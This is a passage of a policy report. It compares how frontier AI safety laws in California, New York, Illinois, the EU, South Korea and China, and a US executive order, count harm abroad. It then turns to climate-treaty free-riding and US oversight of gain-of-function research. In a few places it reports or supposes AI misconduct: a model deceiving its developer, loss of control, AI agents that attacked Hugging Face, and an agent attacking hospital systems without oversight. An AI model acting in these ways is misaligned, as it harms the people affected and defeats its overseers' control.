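The casualty threshold counts people equally in rich and poor countries, but the $1 billion property threshold is harder to reach where property is worth less. An incident that destroys homes worth $400,000 each reaches it after 2,500 homes, but if the homes are worth $20,000 each, it takes 50,000. A loss of $1 billion is about 0.003% of America's yearly output and about 0.8% of Kenya's, so an incident in Kenya could fall short of the threshold and still do proportionally far more damage to the economy than one that meets it in America.

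This bias affects only incidents with few casualties, because an incident needs to meet just one of the two thresholds. All three laws also exclude falls in share value, a kind of loss concentrated in rich countries. But a cyberattack that left a poor region without electricity for weeks might meet neither threshold, because it might destroy little property and cause deaths that nobody could clearly attribute to it.

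### Who learns about an incident

The laws mention the state's own people more often outside the definition. California's legislature opened SB 53 with findings that mention AI's benefits "for Californians and the California economy", including better wildfire forecasting. New York's bill has nearly the same sentence, including the mention of wildfires, with "New Yorkers" in place of Californians. Both legislatures described the dangers as threats to "the public" or to "public safety", without naming a place. The Illinois act has no findings.

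Developers must report what the laws call critical safety incidents. These include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, any death or injury that follows the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over it, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. So a single injury can be reportable if it follows a loss of control, but when a model helps someone with a weapon, the resulting deaths are generally reportable only if the incident passes one of the catastrophe thresholds.

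In California, a developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Illinois and New York allow 72 hours from when a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. This could be any law enforcement or public safety agency "with jurisdiction". The text does not require the agency to be American, so a developer could comply by calling the police in another country, though the duty also depends on what other law requires.

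California's officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The Illinois list is almost identical, and neither includes foreign governments or international organisations. New York's law lets its office share reports with "other governmental entities" at its discretion and consider the need to coordinate with other agencies. That wording could cover a foreign ministry, but the office doesn't have to contact one.

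Foreign governments would also have trouble getting the information in other ways. All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, and their annual summaries will be anonymous. California's and Illinois's frontier AI laws protect employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general or a federal authority, but not those who report it to a foreign regulator. Companies may also remove material from published documents to protect American national security. Foreign governments can still read the frameworks and risk summaries that developers post publicly on their websites.

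Only a state's attorney general can seek the main penalties. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and the other two states raise it to $3 million for repeat violations. These fines apply when a large developer fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes false statements or does not follow its own framework. At the $7 million per life used earlier, the deaths of 60 Americans would be a loss of $420 million, but California could collect at most $1 million for a failure to report them.

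From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor checks whether the company follows the law and its own framework, but nobody has to check whether the framework gives enough weight to harm abroad.

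### Lawful activity of the federal government

All three definitions exclude risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government". If American forces lawfully used a frontier model in an operation that killed 60 civilians, the deaths would not count as a catastrophic risk. The laws do not specify whether "lawful" refers to American law, international law or both. American military and intelligence operations mostly affect people abroad, so the exclusion mainly leaves out foreign deaths. It does not cover other governments, so the same use of the model by a foreign army could count.

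States have practical reasons for the exclusion. They have no authority over federal military policy, and a law that tried to control it would probably fail in court. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a developer. But the interests of the host country and of foreigners differ most over military use.

### How courts might read the silence

American courts presume that a legislature means to govern only events within its own borders unless the statute clearly indicates otherwise. In *Small v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a federal law barring people convicted "in any court" from possessing guns covered only convictions in American courts. A company could similarly argue that "more than 50 people" counts only people in California, or at most in the United States.

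The counter-argument is that the presumption mainly concerns the conduct a statute regulates. In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court said that a statute with no foreign reach still applies if the conduct it focuses on takes place in the United States. SB 53 regulates what developers assess, publish and report. A company in California does those things there, wherever the victims are. The California Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), when it applied the state's overtime law to visiting workers from other states because they had done the work in California.

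Companies could also cite *RJR Nabisco*, where the Court held that private plaintiffs suing for damages under the racketeering law had to show an injury inside the United States, even though parts of the law applied to conduct abroad. The Court thus treated the place of the injury separately from whether the law covered foreign conduct. That limit on private suits doesn't directly affect state AI laws that only an attorney general can enforce. California's legislature also told courts to interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes. The broader reading therefore looks stronger, but no court appears to have decided the question.

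New York's law does contain a territorial limit, as it applies only to frontier models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. The limit doesn't restrict whose deaths count, and any widely available model would qualify. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California's law has no such limit and that including one could help New York against a challenge under the Dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that stops states from interfering too much with trade across their borders. Illinois uses similar wording, but only for its requirement that large developers file a statement about their ownership and contacts.

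### The European Union's "systemic risk"

The European Union took the opposite approach and included its own territory in the definition. Article 3 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has "a significant impact on the Union market". The impact may come from a model's wide reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 55 requires providers of such models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level".

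On a narrow reading of "at Union level", a provider need consider only harm inside the EU. Article 1 supports this by describing the Act's aim as protection against the harmful effects of AI systems "in the Union". On a broader reading, the phrase only distinguishes an assessment for the whole Union from one for a single member state, and harm that starts elsewhere still counts if it could affect Europe. The two readings give the same result for an engineered pandemic, which would reach Europe wherever it began, but differ for harm that stays local, such as a chemical attack in one foreign city.

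The difference is smaller in practice because companies test what a model can do, which rarely depends on where someone uses it. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide companies can use to show compliance, requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company that protects Europeans by stopping its model from helping with nerve agents will usually protect Kenyans too, unless it applies weaker safeguards outside Europe.

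The Act also applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and its penalties are much larger than those of the American states. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, but only on the EU market. So although European law is worded more narrowly than California's, it gives companies far stronger reasons to comply.

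Providers must report serious incidents without undue delay to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes "the death of a person", without limiting where the death occurs. Under the Code, companies have at most ten days to report a death and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

### South Korea and China

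South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. Developers of systems above a computing threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, keep a process for dealing with safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The act does not define these risks by a number of deaths or dollars of damage. Its purpose, under Article 1, is to protect the rights and dignity of the people, and the Korean word used for "the people" usually means the country's own citizens.

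China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exclude companies that develop the technology without offering it to the public there, so a Chinese model sold only abroad falls outside them. The rules are meant to protect national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens and organisations. Separate rules require network operators in China to report serious cybersecurity incidents to Chinese authorities within hours. A voluntary framework that a Chinese standards committee published in 2025 discusses loss of control and other severe dangers, but it creates no duty to foreigners.

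### Washington's voluntary regime

The federal government has no law comparable to those of the three states. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens with America's lead in AI and the administration's refusal to burden the industry with regulation. According to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), some federal officials had become alarmed in April, when Anthropic limited the release of a model that could find and exploit software flaws.

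The order directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains that the director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered". Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes the voluntary part of the scheme, under which a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The order rules out using the scheme to create a compulsory licence. It classifies models by what they can do and doesn't formally consider whose losses count, but the officials who classify them are responsible for American security.

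Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the commitments in the White House Accord, which include monitoring models during training and use, and preventing them from hacking into systems. Those safeguards would protect a Kenyan hospital's computers as well as an American one's. However, the audit reports go to a committee of the company's own board.

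Proposals in late 2026 could change this. Newsom wants California to have the power to shut down AI systems in an emergency, along with minimum safety standards, compulsory outside oversight and a cap on AI systems improving themselves, according to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). A shutdown power would force the state to decide whether a danger that mostly threatens people abroad justifies stopping a local company, a question SB 53 leaves open.

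Congress could also limit state regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would bar states from imposing new risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting duties on developers. One of its sponsors has since proposed letting states keep stricter rules. As of late November 2026, no federal statute overrides the state laws.

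Attorneys general can also use older laws. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face by the company's AI agents. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he called the company a "public nuisance" and asked a judge to order changes to its practices. Those changes could reduce risk for people everywhere, although he sued on behalf of the Californian public.

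### The laws side by side

The table summarises the laws and the federal order.

| Law or order | Harm or danger covered | Territorial words | Who receives reports, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of a listed kind | None in the definition | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Models at least partly in New York | An office in the Department of Financial Services, 72 hours |
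| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Only for the duty to file a company statement | Emergency management agency and attorney general, 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk from the most capable models | "Union market" and "at Union level" | AI Office, without undue delay; ten days for a death under the Code |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Safety risks, with no numerical threshold | Conduct abroad that affects Korea's market or users | Ministry of Science and ICT, which receives the results of safety work |
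| China, generative AI rules | National security, public interest and individual rights | Services to the public in mainland China | Chinese authorities, within hours for serious cyber incidents |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Advanced cyber capabilities | Purpose refers to American leadership | Federal agencies, if the developer chooses to take part |

### Sixty deaths in Kenya

Suppose a large company trains a frontier model in California and sells access to it worldwide, except in China. An armed group in Kenya uses the model's expert-level help to make a chemical weapon and kills 60 people with it.

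Before the attack, California's SB 53 would have required the company's framework to describe how it assesses and reduces the risk of its models helping with chemical weapons. If the company had followed that framework and reported honestly, it would have broken none of its duties under the law, even though 60 people died.

After the attack, the company must report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. That discovery may take months, because Kenyan investigators would first have to find out that the attackers had used AI. The company could dispute whether the risk was foreseeable or whether the model contributed materially. It could also argue that only American deaths count, but this would be risky, since failing to report could lead to a penalty and a public lawsuit.

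The company would also have to report in Illinois and New York within 72 hours, because it sells the model there. If the attackers had made more of the weapon and might use it, the company would have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. The Kenyan police would be the obvious authority to alert, but the laws do not expressly require the company to contact them.

The federal executive order would not oblige the company to tell anyone. European law applies because the company sells the model in the EU. The company should already have assessed the risk of chemical weapons, and if it had signed the Code, it would have up to ten days to report the deaths. It might object that the Act concerns harm in the Union, but someone could use the same capability in Paris, so the AI Office would have good reason to ask questions. In South Korea, the company would have to address the risk under its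 safety duties if the model passed the computing threshold. China's generative AI rules would not apply, because the company doesn't offer the model to the public there.

The result in California depends heavily on how the 60 people died.

| Cause of the deaths | Reportable under SB 53? |
|---|---|
| The model gives expert-level help with a chemical weapon | Yes, if the help contributed materially |
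| An AI agent attacks hospital systems with no meaningful human oversight | Yes |
| Criminals direct the same attack step by step, using AI as a tool | Probably not, because humans were in control |
| A clinic's chatbot recommends the wrong doses | No, because this is not a listed kind of incident |
| American forces lawfully use the model in a military strike | No, because the law excludes it |

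If the chemical attack killed 40 people and seriously injured no one else, it would not be reportable either, unless it caused more than $1 billion in property damage.

The families could not sue under SB 53, since only the attorney general can enforce its duties on developers. They could sue for negligence in California, but the court might decide that Kenya was the better place to hear the case. Kenya's government would know about the deaths before anyone in California, but it would not have the company's records, which could show how the attackers got past the safeguards and whether other users had asked for the same help. None of these laws clearly requires anyone to share those records with Kenya, and whether the United States must warn other countries is a question of international law.

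## What climate agreements show about free-riding

Climate negotiations have lasted more than thirty years, making them the longest test of the theory that countries free-ride on one another. Cutting emissions is the standard example of a summation good because only the world's total matters.

### Small treaties and shallow treaties

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Scott Barrett (1994) concluded that a treaty can do little when many countries share the resource and each may join or leave as it pleases. The earlier model of five equal countries shows why. Suppose that treaty members choose the effort that is best for them as a group, while each outsider stays at the 10 units it would choose alone.

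| Members | Effort per member | Net gain per member | Net gain per outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 450 |
| 2 | 20 | 500 | 650 |
| 3 | 30 | 650 | 1,050 |
| 4 | 40 | 900 | 1,650 |
| 5 | 50 | 1,250 | – |

A treaty of all five countries would break up, because a country that left would get 1,650 instead of 1,250. The remaining four would then lose another member, because a country that left would get 1,050 instead of 900. With three members, no country gains by leaving, because it would get 650 either way. Under these assumptions, the stable number of members is three however many countries there are. With 200 countries, a treaty of three would raise the world's total effort from 2,000 units to 2,060, while the best total would be 400,000.

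The number of countries that can sustain full cooperation depends on the assumed costs and benefits. Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) proves Olson's conjecture that only a "small" number can, but finds that what counts as small varies by problem. Three countries are too many for some problems, while 200 countries can sustain full cooperation on others.

The alternative is a treaty that everyone joins because it demands little. If all five countries agree on *x* units each, a country that drops back to 10 while the others continue gains (*x* − 10)²/2. A credible penalty worth 50 would therefore hold everyone to 20 units, but holding everyone to the ideal 50 units would take a penalty worth 800. Penalties usually hurt the countries that impose them, so threats of large ones are hard to believe. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett (1999)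 concludes that cooperation is often hardest to achieve where it would bring the most benefit.

VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* summarizes Barrett's prediction as treaties that are "broad but shallow, or deep but narrow", and says climate negotiations have repeatedly confirmed it. The two kinds can do about equally well. In the example, a broad treaty with all five countries at 20 units each gives them a total gain of 4,000, and a deeper treaty among three of them gives the five 4,050. Both totals are well above the 2,250 they get with no treaty and well below the 6,250 they could have.

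### Kyoto, Paris and Montreal

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits for industrialised countries, requiring cuts averaging about 5% between 2008 and 2012. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argues that a climate treaty must get countries to join, get members to comply, and require substantial cuts, all at the same time. He thinks Kyoto did none of these. The United States never ratified it, partly because it feared that industry would move to countries without limits. China and India joined but had no limits to meet. Russia received a limit far above its actual emissions and could sell the surplus.

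Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level. By 2005 they were about 30% above that target, and in 2011 the government announced it was withdrawing. The protocol's penalty for missing a target was an extra cut in the following period, equal to 1.3 times the excess. But a country had to agree to its next target, so it could insist on a generous one and cancel the penalty.

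Barrett contrasts climate agreements with a trade dispute. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel that broke World Trade Organization rules. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that could decide the next presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. The threat worked because the European Union could carry it out and the harm would fall mainly on the United States. By contrast, a country that pollutes more to punish a polluter also harms everyone else.

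The 2015 Paris Agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C, but each country sets its own pledge and faces no penalty for missing it. In *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*, written days after the talks ended, Barrett asked whether 195 states had agreed only because the agreement required so little of them. The International Court of Justice held in 2025 that states have legal duties to protect the climate, but its opinion was advisory.

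The United Nations Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* estimated that the world would warm by 2.3–2.5°C this century if every country kept its pledge, and by 2.8°C under the policies then in force. The pledges would cut emissions in 2035 by about 15% from their 2019 level, but meeting the 2°C goal would take a 35% cut and meeting the 1.5°C goal a 55% cut. By the end of September 2025, only about 60 parties had submitted the new pledges due that year. The United States, which produces roughly a tenth of the world's emissions, left the Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026, joining Iran, Libya and Yemen outside it. The same month, President Trump announced that the country would also leave the 1992 framework convention on which the agreement rests.

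The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which every country has now joined, was much more successful than Kyoto. It phased out ozone-destroying chemicals used mainly in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. Some of those chemicals are also powerful greenhouse gases, and Barrett cites an estimate that by 2007 the protocol had cut greenhouse emissions by four times the amount Kyoto was meant to achieve.

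The Montreal Protocol deterred free-riding mainly by threatening to restrict trade. Members could not trade the controlled chemicals, or products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. As more countries joined, Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains, the market left to outsiders shrank. The threat was credible because the ban protected members' own industries by keeping production from moving to non-members. It was so effective that members never had to carry it out. When Russia looked likely to break the rules, they made it clear that they would restrict its trade, and that was enough.

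Barrett points to several other features:

- The limits covered consumption as well as production, which reduced leakage.
- Developing countries had to reach the same end point as rich ones, but had longer to do it.
- The cuts were permanent, whereas Kyoto's limits lasted five years.
- Rich countries paid poorer ones' costs through a fund that had received $2.27 billion by July 2007.

The payments also mattered for fairness. Barrett thinks trade penalties are acceptable only against free-riders, which excludes poor countries that cannot afford to comply.

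The ozone problem was also easier to solve than climate change. Substitutes were fairly cheap, the damage included many deaths from skin cancer, and the companies that made the old chemicals were well placed to sell the new ones. With carbon, every part of the economy uses energy, so restricting trade in all the products that cause emissions would threaten world trade.

### Experiments with a danger point

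Some climate damage may come all at once, for example if an ice sheet collapses. The threat of sudden damage can help countries cooperate. If they know exactly where the danger point is, and every country's share of the effort is needed to avoid it, a country that free-rides brings the disaster on itself. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that in such cases "nature herself enforces an agreement".

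In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, who played a game once in groups of ten. Each student had €31, of which €11 could be spent on poker chips for the group. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips to reach a threshold, each member lost a large sum. Before buying, members proposed a group total and pledged their own contributions, but the pledges were not binding. The organisers did not mention climate change.

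In the simplest version, the ten players together had to buy at least 150 chips to avoid a disaster that would cost each of them €15. If everyone bought 15 chips, each went home with €32.50. If nobody bought any, each got €16. A player who bought none while the other nine bought 15 each would cause the disaster and end up with €22.75, less than they would have got by buying 15.

In another version, a spinning wheel set the threshold between 100 and 200 chips after the players had bought theirs. The group's best plan was to buy 200 chips, which would have left each player with €30 for certain. But a player who bought none while the others bought 20 each would face only a 20% chance of disaster and could expect €37 on average. Each player therefore had a reason to cheat and knew that the others did too.

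When groups knew both the threshold and the size of the loss, eight of the 10 avoided disaster. The other two failed because one player in each gave far less than promised. When the threshold was known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all 10 groups avoided disaster. Of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold, 16 made disaster certain. The other four cut its probability only to between 80% and 93%, and all four suffered it. When only the threshold was uncertain, players proposed an average group total of 166 chips, but groups pledged an average of 158 and bought 77.

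In a second paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg worked out how precisely players must know the threshold. Buying one more of the expensive chips costs a player a net €0.95. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of *R* chips, that chip lowers the probability of a €15 loss by 1/*R*. It is worth buying only if 15/*R* is at least 0.95, so *R* can be no larger than about 15.8. The results from 500 students, in ten groups per version, fit the prediction closely.

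| Threshold | Width of range | Groups that made sure of avoiding disaster | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | None | 18% |

The contrast was less stark in later experiments. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had groups of six play ten rounds, so players could see what the others were doing. Each player started with $40 and lost 90% of what they had left if the group missed the threshold. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 contributed $119 on average. Groups told only that it lay between $0 and $240 still contributed $101, although only 30% of them reached $120. When a warning halfway through narrowed the range to $108–$132,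 70% reached $120, but with ten groups in each version, this improvement was not statistically significant.

Groups can fall short even when they know the threshold. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell report an experiment with 750 people. All 25 groups reached a known threshold that required half of their money, but only 64% of groups reached one that required three-quarters. When the higher threshold was uncertain, 28% reached its average value.

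These were small games between equals for modest sums, and the players had no voters to answer to or industry to protect, so the results are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. Still, the Paris figures fit the same pattern, since countries' pledges fall short of the goal and their policies fall short of their pledges.

### Climate clubs and the European border charge

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus proposed a simpler version of the penalty for outsiders. Members would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge the same tariff on all imports from non-members. In the five-country example, a member gains 400 by leaving the full treaty, so a tariff that cost it more than 400 would keep it in.

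Nordhaus modelled 15 regions with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs of up to 10% on imports from countries outside the agreement. Without a tariff, the only stable coalitions cut emissions very little. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region. At $100, even a 10% tariff brought in far fewer, because staying out saved a country more than the tariff cost it. Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, although a large one probably would. Barrett warns that heavy trade penalties may seem illegitimate and start a trade war.

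The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism is a milder measure that charges importers for the emissions from making certain goods. The charge is in line with the carbon price that European producers pay, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. In Barrett's terms, this deals with leakage by removing much of the advantage of moving a steel mill out of Europe, but it leaves free-riding in place because a country that does nothing about its other emissions faces no penalty for them.

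The payment phase of the EU's carbon border charge began on 1 January 2026 for cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers will start buying certificates in February 2027 to cover their 2026 imports. The charge starts small and grows until 2034, as European producers lose their free emission permits, so trade figures for 2026 are weak evidence of its full effect.

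The EU's carbon border charge has had a mixed political reception. Russia filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization in 2025, and India has objected strongly. The EU exempted importers bringing in less than 50 tonnes a year, about 90% of the total, but the charge still covers about 99% of the emissions. The European Commission also proposed a power to suspend the charge on particular goods, and said in January 2026 that it could use this power for fertilisers, whose price worries European farmers. Turkey passed a law in 2025 to set up a carbon market, and China extended its own to steel, cement and aluminium. Both also had domestic reasons, but a government that charges for carbon at home keeps money that would otherwise go to Europe.

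### Is free-riding the real obstacle?

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue that the evidence for free-riding in climate policy is weak compared with the theory's influence. If governments held back because others might free-ride, they would do more when a treaty restrained the others and less when a large country dropped out. Aklin and Mildenberger find that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do, whether or not a treaty is in force. They think the main conflict is inside each country, between those who would lose from climate policy, such as coal companies and their workers, and those who want it or would profit from it, and that policy changes when one side gains power. Much of the evidence cited for free-riding fits this account equally well.

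Amanda Kennard and Keith Schnakenberg replied in 2023 that the theory doesn't require governments to react to one another. In the five-country model, for example, a government acting alone stops at 10 units whether the others do 10 or 50, because another unit is worth the same to it either way. This version of the theory predicts that governments will ignore each other and that all of them will still do too little.

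Some governments have also publicly made their climate policy conditional on what other countries do. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that would limit American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries. This vote is consistent with Aklin and Mildenberger's account, since industries that would have lost from such a treaty had good reason to promote that condition.

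Free-riding can explain why nearly every country does less than would be best for the world, but it doesn't explain well why some do much more than others. India has the highest estimated damage from an extra ton of carbon, yet European governments have much stricter policies. Wealth explains part of this difference, and domestic politics probably explains much of the rest.

The dispute affects which remedies would work for AI. If domestic conflict is the main obstacle, a treaty will achieve little until supporters of regulation win at home, and compensating the companies or workers who lose from regulation might do more. If governments are free-riding, a change of government in one country will leave most of the problem unsolved.

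### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Agreement is easier on AI than on climate because every country emits greenhouse gases, while the United States and China host most frontier developers. In the model, a treaty between two countries is stable, and each can easily see what the other is doing. Barrett also notes that a cooperative strategy that survives renegotiation between two players may fail with three. But the two hosts would count only their own benefits, so in the five-country example they would stop at 20 units each, when the best level for the world is 50. Agreement will also become harder if more countries learn to build dangerous systems.

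In a weakest-link good, the least careful participant determines everyone's safety. AI safety resembles this only when one developer is very dangerous. Each country would then gain from matching the others' standards, and cooperation would be easier than on climate because the problem would be mostly one of trust. Suppose two developers carry independent risks of 10% and 90%. If the safer one cuts its risk to zero, the total falls only from 91% to 90%, so its effort achieves little unless the other improves. If their risks are 1% and 2%, the same step cuts the total from almost 3% to 2%. Small risks almost add up, as emissions do, so countries again have a reason to free-ride.

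**Harm may come suddenly.** Most climate damage grows with each ton, so governments can watch it and adjust. An AI catastrophe could arrive with one system that crosses some level of capability. The experiments suggest that if everyone knew that level, self-interest would keep most countries below it. Nobody knows the level, and researchers disagree about whether it exists, which probably makes cooperation harder. Smaller accidents could serve as warnings, but in the experiments a warning helped only when it was very precise. Accidents may still change politics by making the danger vivid. Chesterman points out in Just Security that governments negotiated the treaty behind the International Atomic Energy Agency while the world was still feeling the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The AI incidents of 2026 were serious but far less severe.

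A country that builds much stronger AI while others hold back might gain lasting power over them, whereas a country that keeps burning coal while others stop only saves money. The others' restraint makes cheating on an AI agreement more attractive, because a cheater can get ahead more easily, so the penalty needed to deter cheating is larger. Of all the differences between AI and climate, this one makes cooperation most difficult. It matters less if being first brings only a short lead, as the speed at which Chinese developers have copied American models suggests.

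**Developers would suffer too.** The owner of a coal plant bears almost none of the damage from its emissions, most of which will fall on people not yet born. The head of an AI company could die in the catastrophe the company caused, and so could the officials who licensed it. This should make cooperation somewhat easier, if they believe in the danger. The difference is small for whole countries. The American share of harm from AI, put at 3–25% earlier in this report, is close to the 7–23% that the Obama administration estimated for climate damage. But the harm from AI would come within the lifetimes, and perhaps the terms of office, of the people deciding.

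**Safety is hard to check.** Governments can estimate a country's carbon dioxide emissions fairly well from the fuel it burns. Large AI data centres are also hard to hide, because they need huge amounts of power and chips from very few makers. But an inspector who counts chips learns little about whether the model trained on them is safe. Inspectors would have to test the model and perhaps see how its developer built it, information that companies and governments guard closely. Blomquist and colleagues add that some safety work also makes systems more capable, so a country that shares its methods may strengthen a rival. Limits on computing power are therefore about as easy to verify as limits on emissions, but agreements on safety itself are harder to verify.

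The Montreal method might still be adapted, since frontier AI depends on a few traded products, as refrigeration once did. Members of an AI treaty could reserve advanced chips and access to their data centres for one another. But the United States already restricts which chips China can buy, so a threat to withhold them would carry less weight. It would have to offer chips as a reward for joining, and a member that later left could keep the ones it had bought.

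## National oversight of research on pandemic pathogens

Research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic is the closest existing parallel to frontier AI. One infected laboratory worker could start an outbreak that reaches every country, yet each government sets its own rules. The main dispute is over gain-of-function research, which alters pathogens in ways that can make them more dangerous, for example by helping them spread. Supporters hope to learn from it which natural viruses to watch and how to prepare vaccines, while critics think some of it creates more danger than it could prevent.

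Pathogens have escaped from laboratories before. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* lists a smallpox outbreak linked to the University of Birmingham in the 1970s and three SARS outbreaks linked to laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. Few people died, and none of the outbreaks became a pandemic.

### American rules from 2011 to 2024

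In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, announced that his laboratory had made the H5N1 bird flu virus contagious between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached a similar result. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, the US government had paid for the work, and a federal advisory board recommended against publishing the papers. The board, which had no power over the journals, changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared by June. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he sent his paper to an American journal. Both governments intervened only after the experiments were finished.

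In 2012 the US government told its agencies to review the projects they funded on 15 listed pathogens and toxins. A 2014 policy extended the reviews to all such work at institutions that received federal money for life sciences, regardless of who funded the project.

Federal laboratories then had a series of accidents. In the summer of 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax, and that one of its laboratories had shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. That October the White House paused new funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air. Agencies could exempt urgent projects, and the White House asked other laboratories to stop such research voluntarily.

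The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review framework. The department's funding agencies, chiefly the National Institutes of Health (NIH), referred risky proposals to a panel from across the department, which asked whether the potential benefits to society justified the risks. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first years, partly because NIH decided which proposals to refer.

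In May 2024 OSTP, the White House science office, merged these policies into one. Researchers would judge whether their work fell into either of two risk categories, a committee at their institution would check, and then the funding agency would decide. The policy was due to start on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, but it never took effect because President Trump ordered officials on 5 May to revise or replace it.

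### The 2025 order and the 2026 ban

Trump's order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025) ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern", such as China, and in other countries with inadequate oversight. It also suspended such funding within the United States until a new policy was ready. The order set a 120-day deadline for the policy, which came more than ten months late.

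The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for experiments that could seriously harm society and that seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving any of seven results, including making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible and recreating an extinct one. The policy applies to all pathogens rather than a fixed list. A single government-wide body reviews any project that might lead to one of these results and makes a recommendation to the funding agency, normally within 90 days. Researchers must attest in writing to whether their work is covered, and each year the body may audit up to a quarter of the attestations that work is not covered. Violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

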